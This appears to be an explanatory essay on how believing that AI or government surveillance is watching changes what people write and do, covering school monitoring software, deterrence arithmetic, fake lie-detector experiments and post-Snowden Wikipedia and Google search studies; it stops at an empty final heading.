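# How believing that AI is watching changes what people say and do, whether or not the AI can detect it

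## Why belief and real detection can come apart

People change what they write, whom they meet and how they work when they think a machine is watching. Perceived monitoring is a person's belief that someone or something records, analyses or judges what they say or do. The belief and the monitoring can each exist without the other, and a person can act only on the belief.

Many American schools run software such as Gaggle, which scans students' writing and alerts staff to possible danger. Deepfake Watch reported that Gaggle alerted an administrator when a student wrote that they were "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs. Suppose a classmate hears about this and, that evening, starts typing to a friend that the maths homework is killing her. She deletes the line and writes that the homework is long, because she guesses that the software would flag the first version, though it might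 well have let it through.

Two numbers describe how well such a system performs. Its detection rate is the share of targeted acts (here, real threats) that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of innocent acts that it flags. The girl's deletion is a small example of a chilling effect, which means holding back from lawful speech or conduct for fear of consequences. Deterrence means holding back from a forbidden act because one expects to be caught and punished, as when a student decides not to send a real threat. The school presumably bought the software for deterrence and gets the chilling effect too. The term "chilling effect" comes from law. Penney, in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), traces it to a 1951 article by Paul Freund and to free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the following two decades.

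### A rule for speaking or staying silent

The girl's choice fits a simple rule. Let *b* be what sending the message is worth to her, *s* what it would cost her if the system flagged it, and *q* her own estimate of the chance that it will. She sends the message if

*b* > *q* × *s*.

For a harmless message, *q* is her estimate of the false alarm rate. Suppose *b* is 10 and *s* is 200. If she puts the rate at 2%, her expected loss is 4, which is less than *b*, so she speaks. At 6% it is 12, and she stays silent. The threshold is 5%, so a fairly small shift in belief is enough to change what she does.

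The rule does not include the system's true accuracy. If she believes the chance of detection is 6% when it is really 0.1%, she gives up something worth 10 to avoid an expected loss of only 0.2. A student who believes the chance is 2% when it is really 20% keeps writing and loses a net 30 on average with every message. Better software would not help either of them until they heard about it and changed their beliefs.

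Companies that monitor students keep their false-alert rates private, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), so the public learns them only where schools count false alerts themselves. One of these companies, Gaggle, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework.

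Two-thirds is the share of alerts that were false, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that trigger an alert. If students in the district wrote a million harmless items in those ten months (a made-up figure), roughly 800 false alerts would make a false alarm rate of 0.08%. A student who mistook two-thirds for the false alarm rate would overestimate her risk by a factor of about 800.

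Most students will never see either number, but they will hear stories. The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* (2025) describes how police arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's software flagged an offensive joke in her online chat with classmates. A story like that raises both *q* and *s*.

### What false alarms do to deterrence

One might expect that a system people fear will at least make them obey the rules. That depends on what they think happens to those who do obey. Someone who breaks a rule faces the believed detection rate times the cost of a flag. Someone who keeps it still faces the believed false alarm rate times that cost. Obedience therefore saves only the difference:

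(believed detection rate − believed false alarm rate) × *s*.

A person obeys a rule if the extra punishment they expect for breaking it exceeds what they would gain. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, expresses this extra punishment for criminal courts as the sanction multiplied by the difference between the chance of punishment if guilty and the chance if innocent. If people think a system flags at random, they expect the two chances to be equal, so the threat of punishment gives them no reason to obey, however harsh the penalty.

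With messages, people can usually also choose to write nothing. In the table, the loss from a flag is still 200, and a student can send a lawful message worth 10 to him, send a forbidden one worth 15, or stay silent, which is worth 0.

| Believed detection rate | Believed false alarm rate | Net value of lawful message | Net value of forbidden message | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 6 | −145 | Sends the lawful message |
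| 80% | 6% | −2 | −145 | Stays silent |
| 6% | 6% | −2 | 3 | Sends the forbidden message |
| 2% | 2% | 6 | 11 | Sends the forbidden message |

The third row shows a perverse effect. A student who believes that 6% of messages are flagged at random will hold back the harmless message but send the forbidden one, which is just worth the risk. Random flagging does deter a little, since it would also stop a forbidden message worth less than 12. But it puts the same expected penalty on every message, so the people most willing to speak are those with the most to gain, whether or not the rules allow what they want to say.

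*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested how errors in punishment affect theft, using real money. In the first experiment, 48 undergraduates in Milan each had 10 euros and could take another 10 from a randomly matched partner. Detected thieves paid a fine of 10 euros but kept the stolen money, so theft gained nothing when every thief was fined. Even then, 29% stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief was fined but half of the honest players were fined too, 87% stole.

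In a second experiment, 144 new participants each decided once whether to steal. When thieves could escape punishment, 75% stole, and when innocent players could be fined, 92% did. Rizzolli and Stanca attributed the difference to aversion to loss rather than a special revulsion at wrongful punishment. An honest player who paid the fine ended up with nothing, and people dislike that outcome more than they like an equal gain. When the researchers changed the starting sums to remove this imbalance, the type of error made almost no difference. The players knew the exact odds, so their beliefs matched the facts. The experiment shows that people who believe the innocent get punished see less point in being innocent.

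Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questioned the traditional view that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. According to Rizzolli and Stanca, his later argument concerns mistaken identity. A man can be blamed for somebody else's burglary whether or not he commits burglaries himself, so that risk does not change his incentive to commit one. This argument works well for burglary but is weaker for software that reads messages, because the account usually shows who wrote the words and the mistake is about what they meant.

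Rizzolli and Stanca, citing Ehrlich (1982), note that onlookers who do not realise that a punished person was innocent will count the case as a successful detection. A schoolmate who thought the arrested 13-year-old had made a real threat would raise their estimate of the detection rate and might behave better, while one who had been in the chat and knew she was joking would raise their estimate of the false alarm rate and might stop making jokes.

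The formula also assumes that the innocent and the guilty receive the same punishment. When Sarel drops this assumption, false alarms weaken deterrence less if the innocent are punished more lightly. When Gaggle appeared to have found nudity in one photography class's work, a trip to the principal's office followed, which is a much smaller *s* than a night in jail.

### Why a mistaken belief can last

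Experience usually corrects wrong estimates, but here it does so only for students whose estimate of the false alarm rate is below the tipping point. A student who thinks the rate is 2% keeps writing and learns how often the system flags her, while one who thinks it is 6% writes nothing and so gets no evidence about the actual rate.

She would not need much evidence to change her mind. If the actual false alarm rate is close to zero, she could send fifty harmless messages and almost certainly hear nothing from the school. At a rate of 6%, fifty messages would pass without a false alarm less than one time in twenty, so she would have good reason to drop her belief. But she believes each message carries an expected loss of 2, so she has no reason to send fifty.

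Someone who stays quiet because she wrongly believes an AI is watching could learn of her mistake from friends who keep talking. If they have gone quiet too, their silence looks like confirmation. Even people who keep talking may not learn much, because some systems give no sign when they act. In a shadow ban, for example, a platform makes a user's posts less visible without telling the user, who cannot easily tell whether a post was suppressed or just didn't interest people.

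### Fear, conformity and unease

So far, *s* has stood for anything a person might fear. Researchers disagree about what people fear, and about whether they weigh it up at all.

The older view is that people hold back mainly because they fear punishment. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people with something lawful to say keep quiet because laws are vague and courts make mistakes, and he treated the subject as a branch of decision theory. The rule above takes a similar approach. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, later added embarrassing disclosures, identity theft and being put on a watch list to the list of harms.

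Penney considers both versions too narrow and their psychology wrong. He argues that experiments have repeatedly found that people do not calculate in this way, and that many do not know the law well enough to try. He cites a review of research on criminal deterrence that put its effects at "modest to negligible". In his theory, a chilling effect is an act of conformity. When people are unsure whether the rules allow them to say something, or whether anyone is watching, they look to what others do or would approve of, and do the same.

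The classic evidence comes from the 1930s, when the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The movement was an illusion, so there was no right answer. People tested alone gave widely differing estimates. When they answered aloud in groups of three, they gradually converged on a common figure, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone again. Penney also cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel in which people relied more on social norms the more ambiguous the law was.

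If Penney is right, vague monitoring should chill speech more than monitoring with a clear scope. People should say blander things as well as say less; the girl with the maths homework still sent a message. Where the local norm is abuse, the same pressure should produce more abuse. That last prediction shows a weakness of the theory. If silence, politeness and hostility can all count as conformity, a study has to establish what people thought the norm was before its result can be evidence for or against the theory.

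There is also the plain discomfort of being singled out. Penney reviews research in which the feeling of being watched brought on anxiety, anger and distress, and he expects threats aimed at one person to chill far more than general laws do. (For such targeted cases he lets deterrence back in, because punishment then seems close and likely.) Unease fits awkwardly into the rule, because some of it comes from being read at all, flag or no flag. It needs a term of its own, *u*:

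*b* > *q* × *s* + *u*.

If *b* is 10, *u* is 7 and the believed false alarm rate is 2%, the disadvantages of speaking add up to 11. This is more than *b*, so a person who would otherwise have spoken stays silent. If *u* is above 10, she stays silent even if everyone knows the system is flawless.

The explanations can all be true of the same person, but each implies that something different would get her to speak again. Her fear of punishment should fade if she gets a credible promise that nothing will happen to her. She should stop conforming once she discovers that plenty of other people say the same thing. Her unease at being read should last until she believes the reading has stopped.

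### The panopticon and a grid for the cases

The best-known system that relies on people believing they are being watched is the panopticon, a prison plan by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham from the late eighteenth century. In his plan, a ring of cells surrounds a central tower. A guard in the tower can see every prisoner, but no prisoner can tell whether the guard is looking. Because they might be watched at any moment, prisoners would behave as if they always were. In principle, this would work even with no guard in the tower, as long as nobody found out.

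Courts have been wary of harms that rest on belief. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that chilling effects from government surveillance did not give the plaintiffs standing to sue, and described such injuries as self-inflicted. But an empty watchtower that people believe is occupied is the ideal case for measuring the effect of belief, as a grid of belief against actual detection shows.

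| | Detection present | Detection absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief present** | Known monitoring that works. Behaviour may change because of the belief, because of real penalties, or both. | The empty tower. Any change in behaviour comes from the belief. |
| **Belief absent** | Secret monitoring. People act freely and may suffer consequences they cannot explain. | No monitoring and no suspicion of it. This is the baseline for comparison. |

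To isolate the effect of belief, a researcher has to compare the two rows within a single column. People sometimes move between rows without any change in the monitoring. Before June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, most internet users were in the bottom-left cell. The disclosures moved many of them to the top-left cell. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's 2025 book, calls the disclosures a critical early milestone.

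Whether detection counts as present depends on the act in question. The software in Lawrence scans what students write, so detection is present for a student with a violent plan. But it may well be absent for a student who has toned down her messages because she worries that the software can pick up sarcasm about a teacher.

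## Laboratory deceptions: fake lie detectors, staged police recordings and pictures of eyes

In experiments, psychologists have wired students to machines that measured nothing, threatened to send videotapes to the FBI and hung up photographs of eyes. Because the detection was absent or staged, any change in behaviour came from what people believed or, with the eyes, from a cue of being watched.

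### A machine that seemed to read attitudes

*The Bogus Pipeline* (Jones and Sigall, 1971) retells a story about a prince trying to solve a crime. He tells each suspect to go blindfolded into the next room and pull the tail of an ass, which he says will bray when the guilty man pulls it. He has dusted the tail with black powder, and the guilty man, who only pretends to pull it, is the only one who comes back with clean hands. The ass can't detect guilt, but the trick works because the guilty man thinks it might.

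People who fill in questionnaires about their attitudes tend to be generous about others and want to look mature and fair-minded themselves. The psychologists Jones and Sigall wanted more honest answers, and they assumed that "no one wants to be second-guessed by a machine". In a bogus pipeline, researchers tell a person that a fake machine can read their true attitudes, then ask them to predict its reading.

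The experimenters put most of their effort into convincing people that the machine worked. In the most elaborate version, used by Sigall and Page, a student first answered five harmless questions about films and music. A young man beside her pretended to do the same, but he was working for the experimenter and copied down her answers. The experimenter then seated her in another room at a console with a steering wheel that turned a pointer along a scale from −3 to 3. Beside it was a metal box with a meter, connected by cables to some "impressive-looking electrical junk". He attached electrodes to her forearms and told her that the box was an improved electromyograph, a device that measures faint muscle activity. He said it would detect her first impulse to turn the wheel while she held it.

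To prove this, he locked the wheel and read out the questions about films and music. After each one, lights flashed, the apparatus made a noise, and an accomplice next door used the copied answers to move the needle to the right number. On one question the experimenter invited her to try to fool the machine. He then asked her to compare the readings with her questionnaire, and they all matched.

He then covered the meter and moved on to the questions he really wanted answered, asking her to predict what the meter would show for each one. He said he was curious how well people knew their own feelings, and that she could check her predictions afterwards. Students in the comparison group used the same wheel to give ordinary ratings, with the machine switched off and the electrodes out of sight.

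Another psychologist, Cooper, convinced whole groups at once that a fake lie detector worked. His students had filled in an opinion questionnaire earlier in the semester, so he already knew what they thought about legalising marijuana. He announced each student's supposed meter reading over earphones and asked whether it sounded accurate. Most said yes, often in amazement, and the others heard them. If someone disagreed, he pretended to adjust the machine and tried another question.

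Every participant in Sigall and Page's first experiment believed the fake lie detector was real. In later studies by other researchers, some people still believed in it after the experimenters admitted it was fake.

### What people told the machine

In that first experiment, each student had watched the young man answer a telephone and abuse a caller who had dialled a wrong number. Students who gave ordinary ratings said they liked him, while those who thought the machine was measuring their true feelings said they did not and described him as pushy, obnoxious and insensitive. For some students he wore heavy leg braces. Sigall and Page expected these students to be especially reluctant to criticise him without the machine. The results leaned that way, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

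To check whether the machine simply made people harsher, Sigall and Page asked 60 white male students how well 22 traits described either "Americans" or Black people ("Negroes", in the wording of the time). Half of the students predicted the machine's readings and half filled in ordinary forms. The table gives the average answers for two traits, on a scale from −3 (uncharacteristic) to 3 (characteristic).

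| Trait | Group described | With the fake machine | Ordinary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Americans | 0.60 | −0.27 |
| Honest | Black people | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Lazy | Americans | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| Lazy | Black people | 0.60 | −0.73 |

With the fake lie detector, students described Americans more favorably and Black people less favorably, so the machine had not made them harsher about everyone. The obvious explanation is that they had been hiding their prejudice and the machine made them reveal it.

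Jones and Sigall were less sure. A student with mixed feelings might rather confess to bigotry and turn out fairly liberal than claim tolerance and be exposed by the needle. He might also be answering a different question at the machine than on the form. Most people have heard that prejudice lies deep in the mind, so a student who has to guess what his nervous system "feels" may guess prejudice, and both of his answers could be honest. Jones and Sigall also admitted that simply asking for complete honesty might have worked just as well.

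All the explanations that involve the machine require the student to believe it works. They differ on whether his answers became truer, and attitude studies can hardly settle that because they have nothing to check the answers against.

### Dozens of studies later

Aguinis and Henle report in *Empirical Assessment of the Ethics of the Bogus Pipeline* that, by 2001, three meta-analyses had reviewed more than 60 published studies of the bogus pipeline. One covered social psychology in general, one covered smoking, and one covered alcohol and marijuana.

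Roese and Jamieson's 1993 general review combined 31 studies. On average, people at the fake machine gave answers 0.40 standard deviations less flattering than those of people without one. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person at the machine gave a less flattering answer than about 66% of people without one. The effect was larger when people had to guess the machine's output. Guessing may have made exposure feel closer, but the larger effect also fits the idea that people were reporting what they supposed their bodies felt.

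Smoking is a better test, because saliva or breath can show who smokes. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993), in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity…*, pooled 30 comparisons with nearly 6,500 participants, most of them from studies of schoolchildren. The researchers told one group that a sample of saliva or breath would reveal whether they smoked. Some researchers then analysed the samples and others did not. The outcome was the share of people who said they smoked at least once a week.

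The average effect was 0.13, but only 0.05 when larger studies counted for more. In a group where 20% would admit to smoking anyway, an effect of 0.05 means about two more people in every hundred would admit it. Aguinis and Henle cite only the 0.13, which makes the effect look larger because small studies with very large effects raise the average.

The effect depended heavily on how the researchers presented the test. When they only described it in words, the effect was practically zero (0.01, across 19 comparisons), and cartoons did no better. Videos produced an effect of 0.22. Live demonstrations seemed to produce very large effects, around 1, but the evidence comes from a single study with groups of 15 and 21 people. The overall pattern still makes sense, because people need some reason to think that a detector works. A bare notice that writing will be checked for AI use is closer to the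 verbal description than to the live demonstration.

The effect also depended on who was in the sample. It was 0.31 where researchers had used a chemical test to exclude non-smokers, and 0.02 elsewhere. This is partly because non-smokers have nothing to confess. If one pupil in five smokes, a procedure that gets 15 more of every 100 smokers to admit it adds only three confessions per 100 pupils. An average over everyone can therefore make a belief look harmless or useless even when it considerably affects the few people with something to hide.

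One study compared the fake lie detector with the randomised response technique. In this technique, chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question, in this case about smoking, or a harmless one, such as the month of their birth. The researcher never learns which question a given person answered but can still calculate the overall share of smokers. The detector produced no more admissions of smoking than this method did. This is only one study, but it suggests that protecting people's privacy may elicit as many admissions as making them fear that a lie will be detected.

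### A videotape for the FBI

In 1975 Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo, who ran the Stanford Prison Experiment, tried the opposite kind of threat. They asked people for their opinions on marijuana and told some of them that a videotape of their answers would go to the FBI. They also varied whether people were actually taped, which produced the four conditions in the previous section's grid: threat and taping, threat alone, taping alone, and neither.

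One theory predicted that people who feel singled out would avoid giving opinions. Reactance theory predicted the opposite, that people who feel they are losing a freedom would assert it by speaking up and attacking whoever was threatening them.

Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who published Snowden's documents, gives the main results in his book *No Place to Hide* (2014). Of the participants under threat, 44% argued for legalising marijuana, compared with 77% of the others. Those under threat also talked more about "you", "they" and "people", and 31% of them sought reassurance from the person they were talking to, for instance by asking "Is that all right?", compared with 7% of the others.

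A gap of 33 percentage points is very large. An experimenter had asked the people under threat to speak, so they still spoke, but many of them said something safer. This is self-censorship under the definition used here, which includes altering what one would otherwise say, but a researcher who only counted words might have missed it.

The requests for reassurance look more like the conformity Penney describes than a calculation about the risk of prison. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) draw a similar lesson from broader social psychology in *The Conforming Effect*: people under surveillance move towards what they take to be the group's norms, sometimes without noticing. The marijuana experiment cannot really separate fear from conformity, because the drug was illegal and the FBI presumably disapproved of it. Someone afraid of punishment and someone anxious to seem respectable would have said much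 the same thing.

Reactance theory was also partly right. According to Hacking with Care's *The “chilling effects” of surveillance on freedom of speech* (2014), White and Zimbardo concluded that the chilling effect came with "increased disrespect for the government and society itself". The theory predicted an attack, which people may have kept to themselves. White and Zimbardo also argued that if surveillance inhibits people, it breaches the First Amendment, at least psychologically, and that courts should define more narrowly when surveillance is justified.

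### Why one threat brings candour and the other caution

A student who favours legalising marijuana, but finds it a little embarrassing to say so, would probably admit it in Cooper's laboratory. On a tape for the FBI, she might instead call marijuana a bad habit. She believes she is being monitored in both cases, but she has different ideas about what the monitoring can detect and what will happen as a result.

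At the fake lie detector she expects the machine to expose a false answer. Let *h* be the embarrassment of admitting her view, *c* the additional shame of being caught in a lie, and *p* the chance, as she sees it, that the machine will catch her. Honesty costs her *h*. A lie costs *p* × (*h* + *c*) on average, because if it fails people learn both her opinion and that she lied about it. She does better to be honest if

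*p* > *h* / (*h* + *c*).

If *h* and *c* are both 10, she switches to honesty once she puts *p*, the machine's chance of catching her, above 50%. On an ordinary questionnaire *p* is close to zero, so she can shade her answers with little risk of being caught. The copied answers and live demonstrations may have mattered so much because a vague suspicion that the machine might work leaves *p* below 50% and her answers unchanged.

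With the FBI tape, answering honestly is dangerous for a participant. A camera records what she says but does not show whether she means it, so she risks only some discomfort by giving a false but respectable answer.

| What she expects | Honest answer | False but respectable answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine exposes lies | Embarrassing | Embarrassing, and she looks like a liar | Awkward; she would have to leave the experiment |
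| The FBI sees the tape | May get her into trouble | Safe | Safe, if nobody insists that she speak |

Critics of the fake lie detector, as Aguinis and Henle recount, objected on ethical grounds that the procedure forced people to disclose sensitive things and kept them from withdrawing freely. Sigall replied in 1997 that participants could withdraw if the questions became too sensitive. Withdrawals could have skewed the results, because if the people with the most to hide had left, those who remained would have looked more candid on average even if nobody had changed an answer.

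Ostrom, another psychologist, had already objected in 1973 that the method might coerce people into admitting truths about themselves that would damage their self-esteem. Jones and Sigall answered that very few participants had become upset. Aguinis and Henle later surveyed 180 potential participants, who read descriptions of such studies but were not put through the procedure themselves. Most considered the studies ethical and worth doing, though they expected some unpleasant feelings.

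A person can also face both threats at once. If she thinks that software can tell whether she is sincere and will report her to someone with power over her, she has no safe answer to give. In a laboratory she might have to answer anyway, but in ordinary life she can usually choose not to write the message.

### Pictures of eyes

A third group of experiments used only pictures of human eyes, with no machine and often no threat. The idea is that people automatically react to eyes as a sign that someone is paying attention, and behave better before they have thought about it, even though they know a poster can't see.

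The best-known example comes from a coffee room at Newcastle University, where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues reported that people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the price list had a picture of eyes above it as in weeks when it had flowers. In a later Newcastle experiment, eyes also reduced littering, but mainly when many other people were around, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to the eyes.

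Doubts about the idea grew as attempts to repeat such results failed. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the experiments on generosity in two meta-analyses and found that pictures of eyes did not make people more likely to give or increase how much they gave. The following year, Caroline Kelsey and colleagues reported that visitors to a children's museum donated more when the sign on the donation box showed eyes than when it showed things like noses or chairs. They counted more than 34,100 visitors over 28 weeks but changed the sign only once a week, so in effect they were comparing 28 weeks, and a few generous weeks could have affected the result. Their study is a reason to keep the question open, but it is not enough to outweigh the meta-analyses.

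The evidence that pictures of eyes change behaviour is stronger for antisocial acts. In 2019, Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox combined 15 experiments and found that the risk of such acts was 35% lower when pictures of eyes were present. People may be more motivated to avoid looking bad than to look good.

Daniel Nettle and colleagues put up signs with a pair of eyes at bicycle racks in Newcastle. Thefts fell by 62% at those racks and rose by 65% at racks without signs. It is not clear that the eyes themselves caused the change, because the signs also carried the words "Cycle thieves, we are watching you". A thief who reads that and walks on to another rack is probably acting on a belief about where he might get caught rather than by reflex. The total number of thefts may hardly have changed.

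A written suggestion of monitoring can change behavior without a picture of eyes. In *Persuasion, surveillance, and voting behavior*, researchers sent more than 4,000 students one of three letters urging them to vote in a campus primary. Turnout was 37% among students whose letter suggested that someone would monitor whether they voted, 32% among those whose letter did not, and 26% among those who got no letter. People need no demonstration to believe that someone can check a list of voters, whereas a spit test for smoking may need an explanation. In a runoff a week later, all three letters still raised turnout, but the two that suggested monitoring no longer did better than the third.

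## Wikipedia and Google searches after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published their first stories from Edward Snowden's documents, describing how the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records and, through a secret programme called PRISM, took data from nine American internet companies. A Pew Research Center survey in 2014 found that 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about this kind of surveillance. The agency's abilities had not changed when the stories came out, but many more people now believed it could see what they did online.

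This makes June 2013 a natural experiment, in which an event that no researcher arranged abruptly changed one thing and researchers could check whether behaviour changed at the same time. It is rougher than White and Zimbardo's videotape experiment because the news reached everyone at once, leaving no comparison group that hadn't heard it. Researchers mostly had to compare behaviour before and after June, and many other events that spring and summer could also have affected it.

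### Forty-eight articles about terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether people stopped reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He took the "terrorism" keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching English Wikipedia articles. Readers loaded these pages more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. They include articles a nervous reader might well avoid, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment". Penney used the list to identify topics that interested the government, and did not assume that readers knew it.

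To check that the topics were sensitive, he had 415 internet users rate them from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the topics 1.95 for how likely they were to get a reader into trouble with the government, but 2.62 for how likely the raters would be to avoid them if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Improvised explosive devices scored 3.46 on avoidance, and Nigeria scored 2.07.

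Penney analysed the monthly views as an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. Expected views in month *t* are

*a* + *b* × *t* before the event, and

*a* + *b* × *t* + *c* + *d* × (months since the event) afterwards.

Here *b* is the trend before the event, *c* is the jump or drop at the event, and *d* is the change in the trend afterward. The method accounts for growth or decline that had nothing to do with the event. But it assumes the earlier trend would have continued without the event, so the effects of anything else that changes the trend around the same date are included in *c* and *d*.

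### Where the 20% and the 30% come from

Summaries of the study put the fall in views at about 20% or about 30%. The lower figure compares average monthly views of the 48 articles, which fell from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards. Penney calls this a fall of about 19.5%, but the two averages give 19.0%.

The higher figure is *c*, the sudden drop between the two lines. It was 995,085 views, or about 34% of the total for May 2013. Penney says "over 30%", and Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where he was a fellow, gives "nearly 30 percent". The drop between the lines is larger than the drop between the averages because views had been rising and by May were well above their earlier average.

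Both figures include the article on Hamas, which usually had about 72,000 views a month but had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without that article, the sudden drop is just under 25%. Penney found no significant change in the later trend when he included the article. When he left it out, a rise of 41,421 views a month before the disclosures became a fall of 26,092 a month afterwards. This reversal is his evidence for a lasting chilling effect, so that finding depends on removing the article, though he had a good reason to remove it.

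He then ran the same analysis on pages that should not worry anyone, such as those on the Coast Guard, bridges and airports.

| Wikipedia pages | Sudden drop at June 2013 | Monthly trend |
|---|---|---|
| 48 terrorism articles | Over 30% | No significant change |
| 47 terrorism articles, without Hamas | Just under 25% | Rising before, falling after |
| 30 terrorism articles with high privacy ratings | 26% | Rising before, falling after |
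| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% | No significant change |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% | Falling throughout |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Rising throughout |

If English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views at the same time (last row), surveillance can account for only about 10 percentage points of the 25-point drop, as Penney accepts.

The domestic security articles are a bigger problem for the study. Its text calls their 19% drop statistically insignificant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.010, so a drop at least this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times if nothing had changed. The drop did lose its significance after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The drop for the 30 terrorism articles stayed at 25%.

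If fear of surveillance drove readers away, the most sensitive articles should have lost the most. Citizen Lab's summary suggests that they did, but the sudden drop was only slightly larger for the 30 sensitive articles (26%) than for all 47 (just under 25%). Readership of the other 17, most of them on subjects like Nigeria and pirates, must therefore have fallen by more than 20% as well, and fear seems unlikely to explain so large a drop on such subjects. The later change in trend fits the theory better, since it was about twice as large, relative to readership, for the sensitive articles.

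### The Boston bombing, the summer and the telephone

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's study as evidence in its lawsuit against the NSA, in which it needed to show that surveillance had harmed it. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to challenge the analysis, and he and Penney exchanged several rounds of criticism.

*Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) points out that views of the terrorism articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before Snowden's disclosures. The April peak also tilts the trend line for the months before the disclosures upwards, so the line predicts too many views from June onwards and exaggerates the drop. The problem is worst for the most sensitive articles, because these are largely about bombs. The page on ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of some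 explosives, had 138,363 views that April, compared with an average of 49,316 in March and May.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that his model needed no peak in May, only a drop below the earlier trend. He also moved the break to March, April or May and reported that June fitted the data better in 46 of 48 tests. Salzberg replied that many of these tests were duplicates, since a regression on total views and one on average views are the same calculation in different units. More importantly, none of the tests controlled for the bombing or the time of year. The tests can therefore show that June fits better than other single months as the breaking point, but not that surveillance explains the data better than the bombing and the arrival of summer do.

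Summer is a serious alternative explanation for the drop in views. A witness for Wikimedia testified that English Wikipedia traffic tends to dip in summer because students are out of school. Penney saw no reason for people to read less about terrorism in summer than in spring, but Salzberg found significant seasonal changes in views of these articles. The 32 months of data include only three Junes to compare.

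Readers may also have lost interest in terrorism because the news was dominated by the NSA. That could explain why views of terrorism articles fell more than views of articles on bridges, even if no one was afraid. But governments defended the surveillance as a way to fight terrorists, and much of the coverage repeated this, so the disclosures could just as well have led people to look up al-Qaeda.

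*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, noted that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. According to Salzberg, the mobile share of English Wikipedia's views rose from about 12% to 32% over the study period. If readers of the terrorism articles switched at the same steady pace, the switch alone would have removed roughly 18,000 desktop views a month after June 2013, or about two-thirds of the decline Penney found. But a steady switch would not explain why the trend turned in June or why views dropped so suddenly.

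Later data weigh against a lasting effect. Salzberg followed the Wikipedia articles to 2018 and found no long-term decline in readership. Penney objected that the newer counts included views from phones and the older ones did not, so Salzberg added an estimate of mobile views to the older counts. He admitted that the adjustment was rough, but with it, readership in 2015 and 2016 was still at or above its 2012–2014 level.

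The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to hear Wikimedia's appeal, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. The evidence from both sides makes a sudden chilling effect of several per cent plausible, but not one of 30%, and it offers little support for a permanent effect.

### Google searches in 41 countries

The privacy campaigner Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker had already studied Google searches, and Penney borrowed much of his design from them. Their study eventually covered 41 countries. According to Priceonomics, they started with the same Homeland Security keywords and added other terms, including relatively neutral ones. They then asked people to rate how likely each search was to get them into trouble with the US government and, separately, with a friend. Vice reports that the first version of the study used nearly 6,000 raters.

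The two ratings make this a sharper test than the Wikipedia study. A general change in how people use Google should affect all kinds of terms, whereas fear of the NSA should mainly affect those that seem likely to bring trouble with the government. The American results fit the second pattern. US searches for government-sensitive terms fell by about 5%, according to Tucker's summary in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", although users abroad did.

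Americans' searches for some terms fell by about one in twenty after the disclosures. Some press reports said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

The exact size of this small fall is less certain, because the estimate varied between versions of the study. The first version gave a fall of about 2.2 percentage points. Another gave a fall of roughly 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. Salzberg noted that in the 2017 version, the result shrinks and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for additional variables. All of these estimates are falls, which is some evidence that the decline was real, but the exact 5% figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

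Google Trends, the public tool that supplied the search data, gives each term's share of all searches, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. A term's score can therefore fall simply because people search more for other things. Marthews and Tucker's comparison with neutral terms helps account for this, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that searches fell because terrorism had dropped out of the news. The data that Penney reviewed also ended in December 2013, too early to show whether the fall lasted.

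The effect might have faded. Search interest in the NSA rose sharply after the disclosures and soon began to fall, though it was still about twice its earlier level when Lawfare published *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA*. Sören Preibusch, whose work Penney discusses, examined Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. He found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures but the change "faded quickly".

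### Moving to another search engine

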